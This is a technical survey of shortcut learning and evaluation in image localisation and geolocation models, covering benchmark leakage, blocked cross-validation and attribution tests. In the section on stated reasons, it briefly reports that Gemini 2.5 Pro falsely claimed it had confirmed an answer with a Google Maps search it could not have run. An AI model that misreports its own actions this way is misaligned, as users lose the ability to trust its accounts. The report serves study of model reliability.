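| Nearest-neighbour retrieval | 70.7% | 3 | 42.4% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4% | 4 | 66.4% | 1 |
| QuadTree classifier | 60.4% | 5 | 20.2% | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.9% | 6 | 57.9% | 2 |

These results are for the subset of 5,000 images from OpenStreetView-5M. On YFCC4k, GeoRanker fell from first to third, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol again rose to first and second. Anyone using the usual rankings to judge which methods threaten the privacy of people who post photos online would have reached the wrong conclusion, at least for people whose images are not in the reference data.

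The vision-language models may also have benefited from seeing the Flickr photos and their coordinates during training. But they rarely reproduced exact coordinates. On YFCC4k, only about 0.5% of their answers were within 10 metres of the true location, compared with 14.4% for G3, another retrieval-based method, when its database contained some of the test photos. The models could still have learned from other photos by the same photographers, but checking this would require access to their training data.

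Some street-view images also have their coordinates printed on them, which a vision-language model can read. Jiang and colleagues found 274 such images in the subset of 5,000. These images cannot explain the new ranking, because even if the two models had got the country wrong in all 274, Gemini would still have scored at least 60.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at least 52.4%, compared with GeoRanker's 47.8%.

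### Preference for the same photographer

To find the source of the lost accuracy, Jiang and colleagues looked at which images the retrieval methods ranked first. In OpenStreetView-5M, nearest-neighbour retrieval ranked an image by the query's own photographer first in 57.9% of searches, compared with 32.3% expected from choosing at random among images at about the same distance from the query. When the top image was 200 to 1,000 km away, the figures were 45.1% and 10.1%. Images that far apart cannot show the same street, although they may show similar landscapes.

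The researchers then replaced each top-ranked image by the query's own photographer with the highest-ranked image by someone else. For the 62,915 affected queries, country accuracy fell from 93.1% to 48.3%. In 71% of these cases, the database contained an image by another photographer within 50 km of the query, but the new top-ranked image was that close in only 2.9%.

Photos by the same person often look alike, so a retrieval method could prefer them for their visual similarity alone. To test this, the researchers measured similarity with DINOv2, which neither retrieval method used. They paired an image by the query's photographer with one by somebody else at a similar distance from the query, with both images inside the query's country or both outside it. When the two were equally similar to the query according to DINOv2, nearest-neighbour retrieval still ranked the photographer's own image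 higher in about 56% of pairs. G3's retriever showed a slightly smaller preference. The other photographer's image needed a similarity score 0.06 to 0.08 higher to have an equal chance of ranking higher.

G3's network had learned only from Flickr photos, so it had never seen images by these street-view photographers. A network can therefore favour images from the same source even if its training data did not include that source. Removing a photographer from the training images does not prevent this if their images remain in the searchable collection. The preference fits the finding by Stojnić and colleagues that image networks respond to camera traces. But DINOv2 may miss some relevant similarities, such as the surface and markings of a road that appears in two images by the same driver. The experiment shows that the source of an image matters beyond what DINOv2 measures, but it does not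 establish how much of this comes from the camera, the vehicle or the route.

### Driving datasets that return to the same streets

Training and test data can also share streets rather than photographers. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examines this overlap in *online mapping*, in which a car uses its cameras and other sensors to map the lane markings, road edges and pedestrian crossings around it. The system is supposed to work on unfamiliar streets.

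The two main datasets for this task, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, assign different drives to training and testing. They were designed for other tasks, such as detecting vehicles, where separate drives ensure that the same car does not appear in the same position in both sets. But the drives covered small areas and often returned to the same streets, so 79% of the validation samples and 86% of the test samples in nuScenes were within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45% and 42%.

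Lilja and colleagues divided both datasets by area instead, keeping the number of training samples the same and balancing the kinds of neighbourhood. They retrained the systems and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many map elements a system finds and how accurately it draws them. The score of a leading camera-based system, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Unlike the photographer study, this comparison used different test images before and after separation. Some of the new test areas could have been harder, but this is unlikely to account for the 46.5-point drop on nuScenes.

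One example also suggests that the systems had memorised streets. After training on the original split, a system called MapTR correctly drew a road edge that other objects completely hid from its cameras. It could hardly have inferred the edge from the images, but may have matched the surroundings to a training sample taken nearby and reproduced that sample's map. MapTR failed to draw the edge after training on the split that separated training and test areas.

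More frames made this effect stronger. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, for a similar number of training steps, raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 points on the new one. Someone using only the original split would have concluded that denser sampling was very valuable.

The ranking of the systems hardly changed, unlike in the geolocation benchmarks. This is probably because all of them were trained on the same overlapping data, whereas the geolocation comparison included models that used no reference images. Conclusions about design did change. Teaching MapTRv2 to estimate depth as an extra task clearly helped on the original split but made no significant difference on the new nuScenes split.

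Recognising a street from an earlier drive counts as a failure here because the car is supposed to map streets it has never seen. In image-based localisation it would be a success, and a test with the same streets in its training and test sets can be fair if the drives were months apart.

### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Wildlife cameras stay at one site and take pictures when they detect heat or motion, so the background hardly changes. Studies of these cameras label each image by its animal, which makes the place an irrelevant feature. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest to test whether a network could recognise the same species in front of a new background.

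The study trained the network on images from ten sites, tested it at nine others, and used a twentieth site to choose among versions of the network. At the ten training sites, it used images from even days for training and images from odd days for testing. Dividing those images at a single date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and animals to the comparison between training sites and new ones.

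| Input | Accuracy at the training sites | Accuracy at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 91.9% | 80.4% |

Cropping away most of the background halved the gap between familiar and new sites, from 22 percentage points to 11. This is consistent with the network relying partly on the background, although cropping also makes the animal larger and easier to recognise. The background outside the crop cannot explain the remaining gap, which may come from differences in camera angle and lighting between sites or from the background still visible around the animal. Beery and colleagues emphasise that the error rate more than doubled at new sites with or without cropping.

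More images from the same sites raised accuracy at new sites only slightly, from 80.6% with a quarter of the available images per site to 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. According to curves that the researchers fitted to their results, the network needed 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new sites as it did at familiar ones with 500. Increasing the number of sites from two to ten made little difference, but the researchers expected many more sites to narrow the gap between familiar and new ones. Later work, such as *WildIng* (2026), still uses the dataset to test how models perform in new regions.

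A network that identifies the rooms of a flat cannot be tested on rooms missing from its training data, because it has no labels for them. Its training and test photos have to show the same rooms but come from different visits, photographers or cameras.

### The dispute over blocked validation

Ecologists have long disagreed about how different the training and test data should be. They often train a model on measurements from a limited number of places and use it to fill in the rest of a map. To estimate the model's accuracy, they use *cross-validation*, in which they divide the data into parts and hold out each part in turn to test a model trained on the rest. The parts are random samples in random cross-validation, and regions, periods or groups of related observations in *blocked* cross-validation.

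*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) recommends blocking whenever observations within a group resemble each other. One of its examples is a model of where elk choose to go, based on satellite tracking of 43 animals in Canada. The model seemed outstanding when every elk contributed positions to both training and testing, but its performance was lower and varied much more when the researchers tested it on elk missing from the training data. Each elk is equivalent to a photographer in the geolocation benchmarks.

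Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, found a larger effect. They trained a model to predict the mass of trees in central African forests from satellite images, climate and terrain. Under random cross-validation, the model appeared to explain 53% of the variation in mass. When they held out whole regions for testing, it explained only 14%, and for test points more than 100 km from any training point it explained almost nothing.

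A model that used only map coordinates did about as well as the one with satellite and climate data. These data were also distinctive enough to predict a point's location to within about 25 km. The model trained on them was apparently using them to locate each point roughly and predict values similar to those of nearby forests. In a photo collection, a camera used in only one region could reveal a photo's location in the same way.

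Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) object in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that blocking can make a map seem much worse than it is. They treated an existing map of tree mass in the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate a model's actual error everywhere. They trained models on 500 points at a time and compared the actual error with the estimates from several kinds of cross-validation.

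When the training points were spread across the whole area, random cross-validation estimated the error nearly correctly. Both methods that kept training and test points far apart overestimated it, and the one that excluded all training points within 350 km of a test point did so by a wide margin. Most locations on the map had a training point much closer than that, so this method tested the model at distances over which it would rarely have to predict. But when the training points were clustered, random cross-validation underestimated the error, as supporters of blocking had said.

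Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing on new locations, chosen so that every location on the map has a known, non-zero chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy even if some test locations are close to training locations, because users will look up those places too. The equivalent for a localisation system would be a random sample of the photos that people will submit, which is usually not available before the system is in use.

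For such cases, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, propose splitting the data so that the distances between test and training points resemble the distances between the map's locations and the nearest training points. The result is close to random cross-validation when the training points cover the area well, and close to blocking when they leave large gaps.

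They repeated the Amazon simulation with four arrangements of training points, from evenly spread to entirely outside the mapped area. Their method gave reliable estimates for all but the last, where every form of cross-validation was too optimistic. No way of dividing a dataset, including the film of the flat, can show how a model would behave under conditions that the dataset doesn't contain.

### What the deployed model will meet

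Much of the disagreement disappears once the evaluator specifies what the model will be used for. Roberts and colleagues accept that random cross-validation may be fair if a model will only make predictions for the individuals or groups it was trained on, and Wadoux and colleagues accept that it is too optimistic for clustered data. In localisation, submitted photos may differ from the reference images in date, camera and photographer as well as in location, and a good test reproduces the differences that will occur in use.

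If a robot maps a building and later finds its way with the same camera, testing it on photos from a different camera would underestimate its accuracy. In the IDOL experiments, a change of robot was enough to lower accuracy considerably. The evaluator should still take the reference and test images from separate visits, because the robot will have to work on other days.

If one camera took all the images, its traces only make the images easier to compare, which is a legitimate advantage. But if several robots each map a different floor, a model can identify the floor from the camera's traces. This works as long as each robot stays on its own floor, but it leads to errors if the robots swap floors. If robots might change floors, the test should include images of each floor from another robot's camera.

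Many systems will meet a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar sources. Jiang and colleagues compared GeoRanker with Gemini 3.8 Flash on YFCC4k without changing the database, leaving out test photos that were in the database themselves. GeoRanker's accuracy within 1 km was 6.35 percentage points higher than Gemini's when the database contained other images by the same photographer, and 9.47 points lower when it did not. If a share w of future photos comes from photographers in the database, GeoRanker's expected lead in percentage points is

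6.35w − 9.47(1 − w).

GeoRanker is therefore the better choice only if w is above about 60%, assuming future photos otherwise resemble those in the benchmark. w may be well above 60% for someone using their own albums to locate old holiday photos, but it is probably far lower for an investigator with a photo from an unknown account.

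## Methods that show which parts of a photo the model uses

Splitting photos by visit or photographer shows how much accuracy a model loses, but not which part of a photo led it to a wrong answer. To find that part, researchers cover, remove or add parts of the photo and record how the output changes, or they calculate how sensitive the output is to each part. These methods can confirm that a model uses a particular object, but they are much worse at revealing a shortcut that nobody suspects.

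### Covering one part at a time

To make an *occlusion map* of a frame of the study, a researcher records the network's output for the whole frame, covers a small square with grey and runs the network again. The researcher repeats this with the square in other positions until it has covered the whole frame. For a network that names rooms, the value of the map at position u is

p(study | I) − p(study | I_u),

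where I_u is frame I with the square at u. If covering the backpack lowers the probability of "study" from 0.95 to 0.40, the map has a value of 0.55 there. If covering the window lowers it only to 0.93, the value is 0.02.

A place recognition network outputs a descriptor instead of probabilities, so Arandjelović and colleagues covered part of each photo with a square and measured how far the descriptor moved, ‖f(I) − f(I_u)‖, where I is the original photo and I_u is the photo with the square at position u. The square was 100 pixels wide, and neighbouring positions overlapped by half. They compared three networks of the same design on Pittsburgh images that were not in the training data.

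The first network, trained to name objects in ImageNet photos, responded strongly to cars and to certain shapes, such as round blobs, which help distinguish the 12 kinds of ball in ImageNet. The second, trained to name types of scene, hardly responded when a square hid any part of the photo. Even when the square hid a distinctive part of a façade, the descriptor still amounted to "a building façade". The third, trained on Pittsburgh images taken at different times, responded to façades and skylines but responded little to cars and people.

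Ignoring cars does not by itself make a network good at recognising places. The scene network's recall@1 was only 24.8%, even lower than the object network's.

Arandjelović and colleagues did not publish a map for the network trained on images from the same time. Such a map would have been the most direct check of their explanation that this network had learned to rely on parked cars. They published only example maps and did not report the average response to cars.

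A large change in the descriptor also does not show whether the covered part was helping. Hiding a car might move the descriptor away from the correct reference image or towards it. To tell these apart, an evaluator can measure the distances to the correct image and to the closest wrong one, before and after covering the car. If covering the car reduces the margin by which the correct image is closer, the car was helping.

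### Gradients

An occlusion map requires running the network once for every position of the square. Gradient-based methods are faster because they use the same calculation that adjusts a network during training. For each pixel xᵢ, they compute ∂s/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score s for an answer such as "study" would change if that pixel changed slightly. The resulting attribution map marks the pixels to which the score is most sensitive.

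Gradient-based saliency maps, which show how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel, are often speckled. A method called SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to several copies of the photo and averaging their maps.

Grad-CAM, another common method, works on a late layer of the network. This layer contains a set of coarse grids A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which records where in the photo the network detected a particular feature. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, and then computes

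map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

A cell gets a high value if it contains features that raise the score for "study". In a standard ResNet-50 with photos 224 pixels wide, the last grid has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a 32-pixel square. If the backpack and the chair under it fall in the same cell, the map cannot show which of them raised the score.

Gradients and occlusion maps can disagree about the same photo because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while an occlusion map measures the effect of hiding a whole region.

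### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers use two tests to check whether the regions marked on an attribution map matter to the model. In a *deletion test*, they cover the marked regions and measure how far accuracy falls. A large drop means the model cannot do as well with only the rest of the photo. In an *insertion test*, they cover everything except the marked regions. If accuracy stays high, those regions are enough for the model to answer correctly.

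In *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to a ResNet-50 that names the country where a street-view image was taken. They trained it on 100,000 images from France, India and Japan, and it named the correct country for 86.3% of the 600 images used to evaluate the method.

Attribution maps tend to mark diffuse areas, so the researchers used an image segmentation model to cut these areas into object-like pieces. They scored each piece by the geometric mean of three numbers: the fraction of it that overlapped with strongly marked pixels, its average attribution and the attribution at its centre. A curved guard rail could therefore score zero if its geometric centre fell on an unmarked part of the road. The researchers put a slightly enlarged rectangle around each remaining piece and used these crops in the tests.

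Covering any large part of a photo is likely to lower accuracy, so the experiment needed a control. It used random crops of similar size and coverage, chosen ten times for each image. Covering the crops chosen with the attribution map lowered accuracy more than covering random ones, and keeping only the chosen crops preserved more accuracy than keeping only random ones. This held for all four attribution methods and all three segmentation models tested.

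The amount of the image covered also affects comparisons between segmentation models. SAM2 did poorly in the deletion test, possibly because it produced few pieces, so the test removed little of the image. The newer SAM3 produced many more pieces and did better in both tests.

The pieces included vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings, although some were only parts of objects or had no recognisable shape. Durrieu and colleagues tested all the pieces from an image together, so their results do not show how much the vehicles alone contributed.

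### Influence does not make a cue spurious

Even a strong effect from vehicles would not show that the network had learned a shortcut. An auto-rickshaw is good evidence that a street is in India, but the bonnet of one contributor's car is only evidence of who took the picture, and an attribution map could mark both equally strongly.

The same problem arises in the flat. Suppose the owner had nailed the red backpack to the study wall as a decoration ten years ago. If the 1,000 frames looked the same, the trained network and its attribution maps would be the same too, but the backpack would be a reliable landmark. To decide whether the backpack is a spurious cue, the evaluator needs to know how long it will stay there, and the frames don't show that.

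In *Empty Cities*, Bescos, Cadena and Neira tested a system that estimates a car's path from changes between successive video frames. In several real drives where most other vehicles were parked, the system was most accurate with the original images. Ignoring the vehicles made it less accurate because they were close to the camera, and nearby points are especially useful for estimating the camera's movement. The same parked cars could mislead a system that returns to the street a week later, because they may have moved.

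### Painting objects out

Bescos and colleagues also tested how movable objects affect place recognition. They used a driving simulator, which can render the same street with and without vehicles and pedestrians. One network marks these objects, including parked vehicles, and a second replaces them with a plausible background. During training, the researchers weighted errors in the replaced areas more heavily. If vehicles covered a tenth of the image, each of their pixels counted nine times as much as a background pixel, so the two areas had equal influence.

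For the place recognition test, the researchers rendered two routes that returned to the same streets and counted two images as the same place if they were less than 10 metres apart. They compared the original images, the same images with vehicles and people painted out, and images of truly empty streets. The vehicles and people had slightly worsened NetVLAD's results, and painting them out recovered some of that loss. In one example, NetVLAD matched two views of the same street only after the researchers had painted out the objects.

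An older matching method, which compares how often each small pattern occurs in two images, benefited less. The researchers suggest that the painted backgrounds contained few of the patterns that the method counts.

The quality of the painting also affected the results. When Bescos and colleagues used a simple method that spreads the surrounding colours into the gap, NetVLAD hardly improved. With another learned method, NetVLAD's results on the second route got worse. They explain that NetVLAD can partly ignore vehicles, but not the altered regions. A drop in accuracy after an edit may therefore come from the edit itself. A grey square could have the same effect, because photos seldom contain one.

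The truly empty streets avoid this problem, so they give the cleanest measure of how much the objects affected matching. The effect on NetVLAD was small, but a network trained on a single visit might not cope as well.

### When several cues point to the same place

A deletion test can miss a cue if the photo contains another that leads to the same answer. Suppose a network's score for "study" is the larger of two numbers, b = 0.9 for the backpack and w = 0.8 for the window:

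s = max(b, w).

Suppose a network's score for "study" is the larger of two values, b and w, where b is 0.9 if a backpack is visible, w is 0.8 if the study window is visible, and each is 0 otherwise. In a photo that shows both, the gradient is 1 for b and 0 for w, so a gradient-based attribution map marks only the backpack. Deleting the backpack lowers the score only from 0.9 to 0.8, and deleting the window does not change it, so a deletion test alone would suggest that neither matters much. An insertion test gives a score of 0.9 for the backpack alone and 0.8 for the window alone, which shows that either is enough for a high score. If the backpack is later moved to the hallway, the network will still give "study" a score of 0.9 there.

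Large vision-language models show similar behaviour. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes editing photos to protect people's privacy by making such models misjudge where the photos were taken. In one example, a model answered that a street was in Columbus, Ohio, and its explanation relied mainly on the Tiffany & Co. and Gucci shopfronts. When the researchers removed the Tiffany façade, the model still answered Columbus and cited other features. When they instead added a plaque with the name of José Martí, the Cuban writer, the answer changed to Coral Gables, Florida.

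They also compared different edits on 172 photos in the style of social media posts, using OpenAI's o3 both to choose the cue and to locate the edited photo.

| Edit to the chosen cue | Correct country | Correct city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 28.6% |
| Covered with a white patch | 95.5% | 25.4% |
| Removed and painted over | 95.6% | 22.1% |
| Replaced with a less informative or misleading cue | 75.9% | 15.4% |
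| Misleading cue added | 71.4% | 13.2% |

Removing the chosen cue lowered country accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while adding a misleading one lowered it by 26.

However, the chosen cue was not always the most important one. Xu and colleagues ranked cues by 0.8 × (1 − area) + 0.2 × relevance, where area is the share of the photo that the cue covers and relevance is o3's estimate. A sign covering 5% of the photo with a relevance of 0.5 scores 0.86, while a façade covering 30% with a relevance of 1 scores 0.76. Deleting the sign might change little even if the model depended heavily on the façade.

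Adding a misleading cue to a photo can reveal a shortcut only if the cue should not affect the answer, as with the backpack in a hallway frame. A plaque that names a place is reasonable evidence and could mislead a person too. If adding one changes the model's answer, this shows that the model responds to plaques, but not that it used a shortcut to locate the original photo.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a model's *spurious score* using images that lack the suspected cue and that the model assigns to other classes. The score is the share of answers that switch to the class associated with the cue when it is added. If the cue is a backpack associated with the study, and pasting it into 100 hallway images changes the answer to "study" in 90 of them, the score is 0.9. In their experiments,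 they treated a model as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85 and as not relying on it if its score was below 0.1.

The hallway lacks the study's redundant cues, so they cannot hide the backpack's effect in this test. The test can still miss a rule that needs several incidental cues at once, such as the backpack, a jacket and the afternoon light. Pasted objects may also leave traces of editing. Physically swapping objects between rooms avoids this problem.

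### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The spurious score requires someone to suspect the backpack first. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations of a model's behaviour could help people find shortcuts they did not already suspect. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, assess X-rays of knees and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave every image of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

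For images with the tag, the similarity score measures how closely each attribution map matches an ideal map that marks only the tag. It is close to 0 for unrelated maps and 1 for identical ones. The table compares networks that relied on the tag with networks that ignored it.

| Attribution method | Bone age: relied on tag | Bone age: ignored tag | Dog breeds: relied on tag | Dog breeds: ignored tag |
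|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when the network ignored it. In the dog-breed task, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more for the network that ignored the tag. A bright patch over the backpack could be a similar false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

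Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating without any explanation was 4. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a concept affects a prediction, but the user has to choose the concept.

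Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. In their simple example, a map of random noise scored 0.965 on the measure used in the table above, while a perfect map scored 1. They proposed training a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether the model relied on a shortcut. If the classifier's accuracy is no better than the 50% expected from guessing, it has extracted no useful information from the explanations.

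This classifier was trained and tested on attribution maps from 100 models that relied on a given shortcut and 100 that did not. On images of simple shapes, it correctly classified 80% of attribution maps from new models when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise across the whole image. It did better than chance even on images without the shortcut. Attribution maps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people usually miss.

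This only partly answers the objection, because Cardozo and colleagues had to know the shortcut to build the models they trained the classifier on. The owner of the flat could not build such models for a cue they had not thought of.

A map of regions is especially unsuitable for cues that affect every pixel, such as the phone's exposure or the way it compresses files. Stojnić and colleagues used a different test for compression. They first gave the test photo and reference images of the same object one compression setting and all other images another. Then they made the test photo share its setting with the wrong reference images instead. The difference in accuracy showed how much compression affected the answer, without locating its effect in the image. But this test also requires researchers to already suspect a particular cue.

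More recent methods try to find the suspects automatically. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, noted that averaging attribution maps over a dataset can hide shortcuts that affect only some of its images. They compare three models on each photo:

- the model under examination
- a reference model trained on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced across the labels
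- a model trained to predict the attribute itself

In the example of hair colour in celebrity portraits, the attribute is gender. The method divides each photo into a grid and ranks the cells by attribution for each model. It then removes from the other two rankings whatever the reference model's ranking can explain, and correlates what remains. A high correlation suggests that the examined model uses the same regions as the model that predicts gender. Finally, the method groups photos with similar patterns.

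In the portraits, the regions linked to the shortcut were mostly low in the image, around clothing and background, while those linked to the intended task were around the hair. Across five datasets, the 20% of images that the method rated riskiest contained well over 20% of the model's errors. Covering the shortcut regions had inconsistent effects. On Waterbirds, it largely preserved accuracy but widened the gap between the best and worst groups. Achara and colleagues do not consider these tests conclusive, partly because covering regions makes images unlike those the model was trained on.

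The method can find where a shortcut appears and which photos it affects, but someone must first name the attribute. For the flat, the natural attribute would be the visit. But each room was visited only once, so a model that predicts the visit is the same as one that predicts the room, and no balanced training set exists.

Other methods do not need a named attribute, but they need different outside information. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) treats a visual concept as suspicious if a network relies on it to recognise a class although the two rarely appear together in unbiased data. In the film of the flat, the backpack and the study always appear together, so the method would need images from other days to flag the backpack.

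*UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text, first lists attributes that correlate with the labels in the training data and then tests which ones the classifier uses. In the flat, the first step would list both the window in the study and the backpack, because both predict the room perfectly, and a person would still have to decide which of them will stay there.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that groups the sounds that recur in explanations of a model's predictions. A person then checks the groups. In controlled tests, the method revealed that a model was using laughter to detect applause. A similar method for photos could show a flat's owner that a backpack recurs in explanations for "study", even if they had never suspected it. That would be an advance over inspecting explanation maps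 one by one, but the tests so far involve sound.

### Reasons that a model gives in words

Researchers can also ask a vision-language model directly what it used. For *GeoRC*, Talreja and colleagues compared the reasons such models gave for their answers with 800 explanations by the three expert GeoGuessr players. Another language model scored the agreement from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated reasonably well with the experts' scores, at 0.69.

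| Source of the reasons | Agreement with experts | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Language model told the location but not shown the photo | 18.1 | – |

Models that located photos more accurately did not always give better reasons. GPT-4.1's reasons matched the experts' about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, but GPT-4.1 named the correct country much less often. Qwen3-VL was right about almost two thirds of the photos, yet its reasons scored little better than those of a language model without access to the photos.

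The researchers found that models often stated a conclusion first and then gave the remaining points as justification. The models also cited some features that were not in the photo. Once, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered Ukraine and added that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location, but it had no access to tools and could not have run the search.

*GeoRC* measures how closely a model's stated reasons resemble an expert's, but it does not test whether the model used those reasons to reach its answer. A model could cite bollards and road markings, as an expert would, while relying on the camera quality. A low score does not prove that an explanation is false, because different clues can lead to the same country, and even the experts' agreement with one another scored only 56.7.

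Editing the photo can test a stated reason more directly. In the Columbus example, the model's explanation relied mainly on the shopfronts, but removing one of them did not change its answer. Stated reasons still have some value. When Xu and colleagues edited the cue that o3's analysis had ranked highest, its city accuracy fell to 9.4%, compared with 16.3% for a randomly chosen cue and 20.6% for the lowest-ranked one. The ranking also favoured small cues, so this result does not show how much o3's own judgement contributed. If a model names the backpack as its reason for answering "study", the backpack is worth testing, but it can still be worth testing when the model does not mention it.

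## How to test and improve a model trained on a small set of photos

Anyone who knows which photos belong to the same visit can test a localisation model for shortcuts. Suppose the owner of the flat has now walked through it on four days and filmed all five rooms each time. This gives four visits to each room and, at 50 frames per visit, 1,000 frames in total. The red backpack was in the study on the first three walks and in the hallway on the fourth. The owner trains a network to name the room and gets the results below. All figures in this example are invented.

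| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Random split | 97% of frames correct |
| Held-out walks | 64% of frames correct |
| Permanent structure covered, random split | 90% of frames correct |
| Permanent structure covered, held-out walks | 35% of frames correct |
| Hallway photos with the red backpack | 22 of 40 labelled "study" |
| Hallway photos with an unfamiliar backpack | 3 of 40 labelled "study" |

### Compare a random split with held-out walks

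The owner starts by recording the room, walk, time and phone for every frame, along with anything that affects the light, such as a closed curtain. File timestamps usually show where one walk ends and the next begins. The owner also has to remove duplicates before splitting the data. For *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) collected photos of small bronze dwarf statues in the Polish city of Wrocław and found 36 files that appeared under the names of different statues.

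The owner then trains the network on three walks, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each walk has been the test walk once. All five rooms of a walk have to stay on the same side of the split, because they share the same daylight and a backpack in the hallway cannot also be in the study on the same walk. The random split should also use 750 frames for training and 250 for testing, so that the amount of training data does not affect the comparison.

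The 97% measures how well the network recognises other frames from walks in its training data. The 64% is a better estimate of its accuracy on a new day with the same phone, and it is well above the 20% expected from guessing. The 33-percentage-point gap means that the network relied on something that differed between walks, though not necessarily an object.

Two checks could show that the suspicion of a shortcut is wrong. The first is to test the network on another film shot minutes after the original. If it also scores only about 66% there, new viewpoints explain most of the gap. The second is to look at the frames the network got wrong. A close-up of a bare wall is easy in a random split because the training set contains nearly identical neighbouring frames, but on another day even the owner might not recognise the room from it.

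### Cover the room and keep the objects

For the *masked-structure baseline*, the owner covers the walls, windows, doors and built-in furniture in every frame and trains a new network on what remains. In the example, this network gets 90% of frames right in the random split. Movable objects alone are almost enough to match the original network's 97%, so that score is not evidence that the original network learned the rooms. On held-out walks, the new network gets only 35% right, which is still better than guessing, probably because some objects, such as the toaster, stay in one room.

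Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on medical images in *Mask of truth*. They trained separate networks on whole chest X-rays, on X-rays without the lungs and on X-rays showing only the lungs. They measured each network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For fluid around the lungs, the AUC was at least 0.85 even when a box covered the lungs. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72.

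Their results for glaucoma, an eye disease, looked more reassuring. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 with whole images, 0.58 when the researchers removed the disc along its outline, and 0.44 when they covered it with a box instead. The outline may have revealed the disc's shape, and a mask that follows the study's window exactly would leave a similar clue.

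Boxes reduce this problem, but their positions can still differ from room to room. The owner should therefore train another network on the masks without any picture content. If that network also scored close to 90%, the owner could conclude little about the objects from the result. Visible strips of wall between the boxes could also inflate the score. A further network trained only on exposure time, sensor sensitivity and time of day would show how well the camera data alone predict the room.

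This baseline shows which information the objects contain, not whether the original network uses it. Applying the original network to the covered frames tests that more directly. Sourget and colleagues found that networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. But such images look unlike the training data, and some signs of disease can lie outside the lungs, so this result does not prove that the networks used a shortcut.

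### Move the backpack

An *object swap* tests one suspected cue directly. The owner uses the network trained on the first three walks, when the red backpack was only in the study. They set up eight scenes in the hallway and photograph each from five positions, once with the red backpack and once with an unfamiliar one in the same spot. The network predicts "study" for 22 of the 40 photos with the red backpack (55%) and 3 of the 40 with the unfamiliar one (7.5%).

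The unfamiliar backpack controls for the effect of covering part of the hallway with a bag, so the 47.5-point difference is strong evidence that this network relies on something about the red backpack. *UNMASK* uses a similar comparison for text. It takes examples that contain a suspicious phrase but whose correct label differs from the phrase's usual one, and checks whether the classifier gives them the usual label more often than it does examples without the phrase.

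Several findings could change this reading:

- If a red coat has the same effect, the network responds to large red objects in general. That is still a shortcut, but a broader one.
- If the owner took all the photos with the red backpack in the afternoon and the others at night, the light could explain the difference.
- If the effect disappears when the owner retrains the network from other random starting weights, it is a peculiarity of one network and not a regular result of training on these photos.

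The owner should also photograph the study without the backpack. If the network still recognises the room, it has learned something about the room as well as the backpack. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) tested networks under a similar set of conditions, using photos of animals and vehicles with the cue in its usual class, in the opposite class and absent.

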